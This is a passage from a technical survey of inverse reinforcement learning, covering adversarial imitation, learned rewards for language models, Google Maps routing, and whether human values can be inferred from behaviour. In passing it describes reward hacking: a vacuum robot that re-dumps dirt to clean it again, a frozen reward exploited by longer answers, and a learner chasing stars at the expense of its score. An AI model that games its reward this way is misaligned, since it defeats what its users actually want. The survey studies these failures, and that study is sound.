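where 𝓡 is the set of rewards that the designer considers possible and V_r(π) is the value of policy π under reward r. For Abbeel and Ng's rewards, w·φ with weights of length at most 1, the worst case is the distance to the expert:

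$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le1} w\cdot\big(\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\big)=\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|_2$$

The maximum is at the w that points from the learner's feature expectations to the expert's, as in the projection method.

Instead of handing this w to a planner, Ho and colleagues only take a step in the direction that improves the present policy under w. For a policy with adjustable parameters ϑ, this direction is

$$E_{\pi}\big[\nabla_{\vartheta}\log\pi(a|s)\,Q_w(s,a)\big]$$

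where Q_w(s,a) is the total reward that follows action a in state s. The learner can estimate both factors from its own runs, so it needs no model of the dynamics. It then recomputes w and takes another step.

In the earlier example, actions A, B and C have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the expert's feature expectations are (0.6, 0.4). A learner that chooses evenly among the actions has feature expectations of (0.33, 0.33), a distance of 0.27 from the expert's. The best reward weights are then (0.97, 0.24), and a planner would return A. If the learner's policy has an adjustable score for each action, one gradient step of size 1 instead changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29 and reduces the distance to 0.22. A single step doesn't solve the planning problem, but it takes little computation, and the method produces one randomised policy instead of a list of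 policies to mix.

Gradient estimates from a few runs are noisy, so Ho and colleagues also limited how much each step could change the action probabilities. They trained neural-network policies from scratch on control tasks with more than 600 continuous observations. Their method loses the guarantee of matching the expert, because it converges only to a local minimum, where no small change to the policy brings it closer to the expert.

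### A classifier in place of the weights

Training the policy faster does not fix a poor list of features. The learner that passed close to cyclists, for example, matched the expert perfectly on its only feature. Ho and Ermon (2016) therefore asked, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, what happens if 𝓡 contains every function of state and action.

They proved that if a learner runs maximum-entropy IRL with a penalty ψ on the reward, and then finds the best policy for the learned reward, that policy solves

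$$\min_{\pi}\;-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)$$

Here H is the causal entropy, ρ is the discounted frequency of each state-action pair, and ψ\* is a measure of mismatch that follows from the choice of ψ. The reward no longer appears in the problem. Without a penalty, the policy must match the expert's frequencies exactly. Exact matching is useless with only a few recordings, because the policy would have to avoid every state and action missing from them. If ψ allows only linear rewards with bounded weights, the objective matches the 2004 objective except for the entropy term.

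The penalty that Ho and Ermon chose leads to a classifier, as in generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network. The classifier D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. It maximises

$$E_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+E_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

while the policy takes limited steps towards pairs that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Because the learner's own runs supply half of the training data, the classifier also covers states that the learner reaches by mistake, which plain cloning does not. Ho and Ermon report that their method beat its competitors by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks.

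Suppose an expert spends 90 percent of the time in the right lane and the learner 60 percent. The best classifier that uses only the lane estimates the probability D that the driving is the expert's as 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 in the right lane and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 in the left. If the reward is log D, the right lane earns −0.51 and the left −1.61, so the learner uses the right lane more often. When the learner reaches 90 percent, D is 0.5 in both lanes and the reward is the same everywhere. A new learner trained on this final classifier could drive in either lane, just as it could with a reward of zero.

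### Extracting a reward that survives a change of dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the classifier so that a reward remains at the end. They give it the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a|s)}$$

π(a|s) is already known, so training adjusts only f. D now equals 0.5, the uninformative value, when f equals log π(a|s). At the end of training, f is therefore the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This is a valid reward, but it encodes only the expert's actions.

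Suppose lane changes always work on the two-lane road, and the driver gets a reward of 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left and chooses with the usual randomness. The driver then heads for the right lane with probability 0.71 from either lane. So f is log 0.71 = −0.34 for "right lane, keep" and "left lane, switch", and −1.24 for the other two pairs. If the next car has reversed controls, "keep" changes lanes and "switch" stays. A planner that uses f as the reward in this car drives into the left lane and remains there, collecting −0.34 at every step.

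The remedy is to split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term h:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

In the example, g and h reproduce the four values of f only if both are 1 higher in the right lane than in the left. The difference in g is the true difference in reward, and h is the value function. A planner that uses g alone stays in the right lane with either set of controls.

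Fu and colleagues prove that this works, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are sufficiently connected. A task in which the agent can only alternate between home and work fails the last condition. They also prove a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right policy under all dynamics. In their experiments, the method imitated about as well as Ho and Ermon's when the dynamics stayed the same, and did far better when they changed after training. The demonstrations came from a program trained on a known reward, so the experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether people's rewards satisfy those assumptions.

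### Feature matching without an adversary

Training a policy against a classifier can be unstable because each must adapt to changes in the other. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) returns to matching features directly, without fitting an explicit reward.

To reduce half the squared distance between μ(π) and μ_E, a policy should shift towards actions with a high value under the weights μ_E − μ(π). Multiplying these weights by the successor features, which are the expected feature totals after a particular first action, gives those values directly. Suppose a learner on the original two-lane road, where four in five lane changes succeed, stays in the right lane but switches out of the left only half the time. Starting in the left lane, it accumulates 7.83 right-lane steps, compared with the expert's 8.78, so the weight on right-lane steps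 is 0.95. Its successor features are 8.61 for switching out of the left lane and 7.04 for staying there. Multiplying by the weight gives values of about 8.2 and 6.7, so the learner shifts towards switching. If it had accumulated more right-lane steps than the expert, the weight would be negative and it would shift towards staying.

The program learns its features from experience, along with the policy, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. The guarantee still requires the expert's reward to be a weighted sum of the features. The paper states that nobody can generally ensure this without inside knowledge of the reward, and relies on experiments to show that learned features are good enough.

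### Starting from the expert's states

Small policy steps don't remove the need to explore. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a tree of choices in which the expert always takes the left-most path. With 20 two-way choices, such a tree has about a million paths. Even if the learned reward is high on the expert's path and low everywhere else, an ordinary reinforcement-learning program has to try the other paths to learn that they are bad.

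Swamy and colleagues avoid this search by starting the learner in states that the expert visited. In the tree, the learner can begin at the expert's last junction and try both branches, then move back one junction and try both again. That takes 40 trials instead of a million. They proved an exponential speedup in general and found a significant one on continuous control tasks.

The trick is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a real robot, which cannot be started in mid-stride. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead uses pessimistic value estimates for actions that lead away from the demonstrations, so the learner has little incentive to explore there.

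Expert states can also be the wrong starting points when the learner cannot match the expert. If a truck learns from a sports car's drives, it may practise from positions it could never reach by itself and not from those it does reach. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves that such learners should start from a broader set of states, which includes those that the best policy available to them would visit. However, the designer doesn't know that policy in advance.

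### How the error falls with more demonstrations

All these methods reduce computation, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how many demonstrations IRL needs, assuming exact planning. They bound the error in the weights and also how much further the learner's distribution over trajectories is from the expert's, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, than the best that any reward in the class could achieve. With n demonstrations, this excess falls in proportion to 1/n, where earlier analyses had given 1/√n. Reducing it tenfold therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. They also prove that when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model, no method can improve on their rate for the squared error in the weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

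IRL compares less favorably with cloning. With deterministic dynamics and d reward features, IRL's error is of order d/n. A cloned policy reaches the same order if d features describe the log-probabilities of its actions. The two methods are equivalent in this case if cloning considers only policies that are optimal for some reward in the class. IRL therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the reward is simpler than the policy, as on Abbeel and Ng's grid, and cloning needs fewer when the policy is simpler. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves testing its rates on practical problems to future work.

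### Routes in Google Maps

Planning in every round is sometimes practical, as on a road network, where the dynamics are known and deterministic and fast programs for finding the best route already exist. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) learns route preferences from hundreds of millions of demonstrated trips on a network with hundreds of millions of states, far more than the taxi model of Pittsburgh has.

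At that size, ordinary route planners need little computation but assume a perfectly consistent driver, while the randomised policies of the maximum-entropy model tolerate inconsistent drivers but need a lot of computation. The system's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, combines the two, and its planning horizon determines how much of the heavier computation it does. The engineers also compressed the road graph, divided the world into regions that computers could process in parallel, and found better starting values for the calculation.

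The resulting policy improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent worldwide. This is the strongest evidence so far that IRL can be useful on a large scale, and the paper describes its study as the largest published one of IRL in a real-world setting. But routing is unusually well suited to IRL, because drivers everywhere produce demonstrations without being asked and the map supplies the dynamics, which Finn and colleagues lacked.

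### Language models as policies

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. A demonstration is a prompt with an answer written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on such answers, minimises

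$$-\log\pi(y|x)=-\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

over prompts x and expert answers y. Each term is a classification problem with the text so far as the input and the expert's next token as the label. This is behavioural cloning, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain. Like a cloned driver, the model sees only states that the expert produced. If it makes an arithmetic slip, it has to continue from a line that no expert wrote.

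Zeng and colleagues note that the dynamics of language are deterministic and form a tree, which makes them simpler than those of the tasks researchers usually use to study cloning. This removes some obstacles to IRL, because the learner knows the dynamics exactly and can start from any of the expert's states by copying the expert's text up to that point.

However, Fu and colleagues' way of removing shaping terms does not work in the tree. Each text has only one predecessor, so a shaping term that compares the two depends only on the current text, and a reward that depends only on the state can still contain it. A learned reward for single tokens may therefore move credit from one part of an answer to another without changing which answers are best. A designer can avoid this problem by treating the whole answer as one action with one reward.

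### A reward over eight properties of an answer

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) takes that approach. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, its length and the shares of several topics. A logistic classifier uses 44 terms, made up of these features, their squares and their pairwise products, to separate the expert's answers from the model's. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's probability that an answer is the expert's. The squares let the reward peak at a moderate length or score. As the model changes, PARED refits the classifier to the model's recent answers. A penalty also keeps the model close to a fixed reference version.

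The main experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 4,000 demonstrations of how to answer adults and children. Despite the paper's title, another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations. A third model judged each trained version against the original. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained version won, excluding ties.

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
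|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0 | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| Maximising the two quality scores | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other, and here the expert's answer always counted as the better one. PARED did worse than plain cloning when it started from the original model, but added almost seven points when used after cloning. With only 500 demonstrations, its win rate was 64.6 percent from the original model and 65.5 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 57.9 percent for fine-tuning alone. So demonstrations can still provide a useful signal after a model has learned to copy them.

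It is less certain that the learned reward caused the improvement. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a reward once and then froze it, and that reward favored longer answers. The model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, its win rate after fine-tuning was only 58.1 percent, and the classifier rated its answers as more expert-like than the expert's own. Refitting the reward fixed this, but so did removing the length feature, which gave a win rate of 83.7 percent with a frozen reward. Starting from the original model, the refitted version reached 84.6 percent without the length feature, 12.5 points higher than with the feature. The choice of features was as important here as it was for Abbeel and Ng.

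Results also varied between models. On Gemma 3-4B, PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8 percent of comparisons, but simply maximising the two quality scores won 75.9 percent. Another language model produces those scores, so the reward doesn't rest on demonstrations alone, even though nobody had to compare answers for this task. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their single judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

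### Rewards for steps of reasoning

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer, but that check doesn't show which steps were good. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for every token from expert solutions. It uses the guided cost learning objective, with the language model as the policy that supplies the samples.

Importance weights are sensitive to small per-token differences in long texts. If two 500-token answers differ by 0.01 per token in reward minus log-probability, their weights differ by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and one answer dominates the average. Wu and colleagues limit the numerical problems by computing the weights on a logarithmic scale and using the average reward per token in the reward model's loss. They also treat the model's own correct solutions as additional expert data and only its failures as policy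 data. This made training more stable, but the learned reward partly reflects the answer checker, not only the expert.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the expert solutions, four for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems. The policy's reward was the result of the final check plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the learned reward. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of rePIRL and five of its seven baselines on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

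| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Cloning, then final check only (SFT+RLOO) | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Step rewards from sampled completions (MCTS) | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| Step rewards from final results (PRIME) | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
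| Final check only (RLOO) | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Cloning the demonstrations made both models worse, so the demonstrations helped only when used to learn a reward. The fairest baseline for the learned reward is RLOO, which uses the same reinforcement-learning method with only the final check. Wu and colleagues claim a gain of 2.8 points over RLOO in mathematics for the smaller model, but the gain calculated from their own figures is 1.8. Most of it comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where scores of 10.0 percent with the learned reward and 3.3 percent with RLOO amount to three solved problems and one. The larger model's gains of 3.2 and 4.3 points are more convincing. Training the smaller model on mathematics took 13.3 hours, compared with 9 for RLOO, so learning a reward increased training time by about half rather than multiplying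 it by the number of rounds.

In two further tests, Wu and colleagues trained the policy on the learned reward alone, without the final check. In the first, the smaller model still improved substantially on three benchmarks. In the second, they froze the reward and used it to train a fresh copy of the larger model on a different set of mathematics problems, with results comparable to training on the final check. This is good evidence that the reward can be reused on similar problems. It doesn't support their stronger claim to have recovered the expert's underlying reward, because many ways of distributing credit among the tokens would train the same policy.

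### What remains of the 2004 guarantee

Abbeel and Ng's inequality still applies to every method that searches for the worst reward in a class. For any true reward r in the class 𝓡,

$$V_r(\pi_E)-V_r(\pi)\le\max_{r'\in\mathcal R}\big[V_{r'}(\pi_E)-V_{r'}(\pi)\big]$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that a learner can use this bound without reproducing the expert's whole distribution over trajectories. With a neural network, the class of rewards is much larger than a set of weighted sums, so the bound covers many more rewards the expert might have.

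The right-hand side is harder to reduce and to check. In the 2004 paper, it was a distance between two lists of numbers, and a theorem bounded the number of rounds the search would need. A neural classifier finds only some of the differences between learner and expert, so a low classifier score may mean that the policies match or that the classifier is poor. The policy may also be stuck in a local minimum. A larger class of rewards also needs more demonstrations before their averages are reliable for every reward in the class.

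PARED could come closer to the original guarantee, because its class contains only functions of eight features. But when training began from the original Qwen model, a classifier could still tell the trained model's answers from the expert's, with an AUC of 0.68 on the main dataset (0.5 is guessing). In the reported runs that began after fine-tuning, the distance between the features of the model's answers and those of the expert's grew, although Qwen's highest win rate on that dataset came from this starting point. The improvement in those runs therefore can't be due to closer matching on all eight features, and the guarantee doesn't explain it.

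In rePIRL's main experiments, the goal is for the policy to answer correctly rather than to match Claude, so the bound doesn't apply. Because the test problems have known answers, Wu and colleagues can measure performance directly.

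## Demonstrations as evidence of what people want

A company can judge a learned reward by whether it produces good routes or answers. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, hoped that inverse reinforcement learning could do much more. If a machine could learn its users' goals by watching them, nobody would have to write those goals down correctly, which people are bad at doing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

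The argument for this approach runs as follows:

1. People act roughly in ways that further their goals.
2. A program can model the ways in which they fall short.
3. The reward that best explains their behaviour also applies in new situations.
4. A machine that maximises this reward therefore does what people want.

It works fairly well for choosing a route through a city. For larger goals, every step is doubtful.

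### Errors that are not random

Even a complete description of an agent may not show whether it has a goal. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose whole program is to start pressing one of two buttons and change to the other whenever an observer presses a switch. The agent might like the first button, in which case the switch interferes. It might instead like the second button and need the switch to get there, or like whichever button the switch selects.

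Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that IRL methods usually assume an expert who is optimal or noisily optimal, whereas people make systematic errors in pursuing their goals. Suppose a student would gain 1 unit of reward by studying instead of watching television, but watches television ten evenings in a row. Under the maximum-entropy model, a student with this preference would choose television on any one evening with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and the probability of choosing it on all ten is about two in a million. The learner will therefore infer that the student prefers television. That may be true, but a student who prefers studying and procrastinates would behave the same way, and each repeated mistake would strengthen the wrong inference.

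A learner can include procrastination in its model of the student, but it has to get the details right. Suppose the student chooses television, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, over studying, which gives its reward ten steps later. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it will infer that the reward for studying is below 1/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.9. If the student's discount factor is really 0.8, that reward could be as high as 9.3. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a wide class of expert models is vulnerable to this kind of error.

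Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far a demonstrator may depart from each of the standard models before the learner draws faulty conclusions about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very mild mistake in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Mistakes in the model don't always do such harm, since the taxi study and Google Maps got useful results from models of drivers that are surely wrong in detail. But those researchers could compare the predicted routes with real ones, and nobody has a record of people's true goals to compare with an inferred reward.

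### One behaviour, several goals

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that better data would not be enough to infer what people want. In his "easy goal inference problem", a program has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

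His reason is that a perfect model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. To do better than the person, a machine must discard some of the person's behaviour and keep the rest, and it needs a model of the mistakes to know what to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought", he writes, "it's the main affair." The usual way to choose between models is to compare how well they predict behaviour, but this can't decide between two models that make identical predictions and differ only in what they count as a mistake.

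Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this worry as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skills and biases. Every row of this table perfectly fits the driver who always follows the 20-minute road south of the lake instead of the 15-minute road to the north.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising the reward does |
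|---|---|---|
| Drives well but never considers the north road | −1 per minute | Takes the north road |
| Plans perfectly | −1 per minute, +6 for the view from the south road | Takes the south road |
| Drives the south road whatever the reward is | 0 | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Copies the driver |
| Seeks as little reward as possible but never considers the north road | +1 per minute | Takes as long as it can |

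Further observations can rule out some rows. If the driver still goes south in thick fog, the view isn't the reason. But a perfect planner could still be rewarded for being on the south road in any weather, and the third planner fits every observation with any reward. The ambiguity about a rational expert's reward is milder, because a learner can reduce it by watching the expert in sufficiently different environments.

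The machine can't play safe either. For any policy π and reward R,

$$\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_R(\pi')-V_R(\pi)\Big]+\Big[V_R(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}V_R(\pi')\Big]=\max_{\pi'}V_R(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}V_R(\pi')$$

The first bracket is π's loss if the person's reward is R, and the second is its loss if the reward is −R. The two losses add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one is half the gap or more. A machine that can't exclude any reward therefore risks at least half of the greatest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

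### Whether simplicity can decide

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Applying a pair's planner to its reward gives the driver's behaviour and takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the third and fourth rows of the table are a description of the behaviour plus a few symbols, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The fifth row is the first row with two minus signs added, so those two pairs are about equally complex.

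Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include how strong this anchoring effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to include answers to questions on which people disagree. When psychologists asked which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

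Armstrong and Mindermann say this part of the case is only a conjecture, and there is a good reply to it. A reasonable pair may be very complicated, but so is human behaviour. If brains produce behaviour by something like a goal and a flawed planner, a description of that goal and planner could be the shortest program for the behaviour. The third and fourth rows would have to contain that program and so would be slightly longer. The argument may also count against preferring simpler theories in physics, where that preference works well. A theory with no laws of nature, whose initial conditions list everything that ever happens, fits all the evidence in physics. However, any program that predicts the driver correctly is enough for prediction, whereas a machine acting on the driver's behalf needs to know which part of the program is the goal.

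The negated pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Suppose the two minus signs add three bits to its description. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so "wants to save time" starts out only eight times as likely as "wants to waste time". Observing the driver can't change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The machine would therefore always have a one in nine chance of pursuing the opposite of what the driver wants.

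### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

A designer can rule out planners that seek low rewards. This is sensible, but it is an assumption about people that the program did not learn by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they think people must share many of them, since people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Syed and Schapire made such an assumption when they required the designer to know the sign of every feature.

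It is unclear how many labelled examples a program would need. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a few, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", are enough. These would let the program use psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without them, it might treat all this text as more behaviour to predict, much as a listener might treat a dishonest politician's speech.

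In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and that the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The program would classify cases similar to the labelled examples correctly but misclassify less similar ones. Language models trained on such text can already explain that anchoring is a bias, which supports the optimistic scenario for textbook cases but is weak evidence about cases that people dispute.

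Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The lakeside driver might be pleased if a navigation system chose the north road, which would be evidence of habit rather than a love of the view. The comparison would probably reduce the number of assumptions needed, but some would remain. Approval is also biased, and the program still has to be told that a gap between action and approval indicates a mistake.

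### A person who knows the machine is learning

Even if a machine infers the right reward, it shouldn't adopt that reward as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person whose morning behaviour reveals a desire for coffee. A robot that adopted this desire would want coffee for itself, which wouldn't help the person. They propose giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, which the robot has to learn.

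Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game between a person and a robot who both receive the person's reward, although only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it as they interact. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, but in this game the person has a reason to teach. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has stayed on the hotplate too long.

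In a small example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25, and make 90 staples.

| Person makes | Person's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
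|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 by making one of each. This choice is best for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 smooth bumps, and the robot inferred the weights θ by maximum entropy. An optimal demonstration went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there. An instructive one was the path τ that maximised

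$$\theta\cdot f(\tau)-\eta\,\|f_\theta-f(\tau)\|^2$$

where f(τ) is the path's feature totals, f_θ is the totals the robot would expect from a person with weights θ, and η sets the importance of teaching. Because the robot matches feature totals, the teacher looks for a single path whose totals lead to the right weights. In the example they show, this path visits both high-reward areas, and the robot learns about both.

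Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, instructive demonstrations gave the robot a more accurate reward and a smaller loss when it acted alone, with both 3 and 10 features. The loss was smallest when the robot modelled the person's behaviour as moderately noisy. A robot that models the behaviour as random learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that models it as perfect can't distinguish between the many rewards for which the same path is best.

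The experiment is good evidence that performing a task as well as possible is not the best way to teach it. However, the teacher was a program that knew the robot's features and inference method, and no people took part. Computing the best pair of strategies also assumes that somebody can program both the person and the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to compute these strategies with exponentially less computation, which also works without assuming that the person is rational. In their larger problems, the simulated person still teaches, and the robot gets more reward for the person by interpreting the actions as teaching.

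Cooperation removes the coffee problem and lets the person supply better evidence, but the robot still needs a model of how people with different goals act or teach to tell mistakes from preferences. If someone makes two staples out of habit, a robot without a model of habits will draw the wrong conclusion.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much these difficulties matter depends on how much the machine has to learn. Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two kinds of learner. An ambitious learner infers a person's preferences about long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. A narrow learner infers more immediate aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It corrects only mistakes the person would recognise as mistakes.

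The ambitious version depends heavily on the claim that an inferred reward applies in new situations. The reward has to cover technologies that don't exist yet and questions such as how to value the lives of people who may or may not be born (population ethics). People give inconsistent answers to much simpler questions, like how to balance their own welfare against that of others, so there may be no settled preference for the learner to find.

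A narrow learner can stay in areas where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano thinks goal inference can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. But machines may eventually make much better long-term plans than people, and people will want to use those machines.

Christiano replies that narrow learning may achieve more than it seems to. People have clear intermediate aims, such as staying in control of their AI systems and learning more about what they want, and a machine could pursue these aims inventively. It could also help people avoid errors while they think through their larger goals, or assist them in making better plans. This approach seems more promising to me because the machine can keep asking its users as circumstances change. But the machine would need a robust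 understanding of what "control" means, and Christiano acknowledges that the link between narrow learning and controlling superintelligent systems is poorly understood.

### Learners that only match the expert

Abbeel and Ng's learner avoids most of these problems because it doesn't need to know the expert's goal. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares their algorithm with his own proposal, in which one program learns to tell a human from a machine and another learns to fool it. He finds the correspondence "essentially perfect". The max-margin weights act as the classifier, and the planner looks for a policy that the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. The weights are useful if they expose a difference in behaviour, even if the expert doesn't care about that difference. A learner that matches the lakeside driver takes the south road whether the driver goes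 that way out of habit or for the view.

The learner therefore also copies the driver's mistakes. Christiano writes that the 2004 method will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of a mixture of policies that matches the expert exactly on those features, but not always of a single policy picked from the list. He adds that matching the expert need not limit machines to human ability, because the expert can use AI assistants while demonstrating, but he says it is an open question whether this would make full use of the machines' abilities.

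Matching can also go wrong when the learner can't do everything the expert does. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't learn to do. A classifier will learn that only humans collect stars, and the learner may chase stars at the expense of its score. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are 0.8 for points and 1 for stars. The learner can play for points and get (0.8, 0), or chase stars and get (0, 0.3). The mixture closest to the expert chases stars in 41 percent of runs and averages only 0.47 points, although the learner could have equalled the expert's 0.8. Christiano proposes that the expert look at what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars, and demonstrate again. The learner can then match the expert exactly by playing for points.

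In that case the expert still demonstrates the task, but changes the demonstration to suit the learner. The instructive demonstrations in cooperative IRL would be a bad choice for a learner that only matches the demonstration's features. If a teacher leaves the coffee pot on the hotplate to show how to deal with it, that learner will leave the pot there too.
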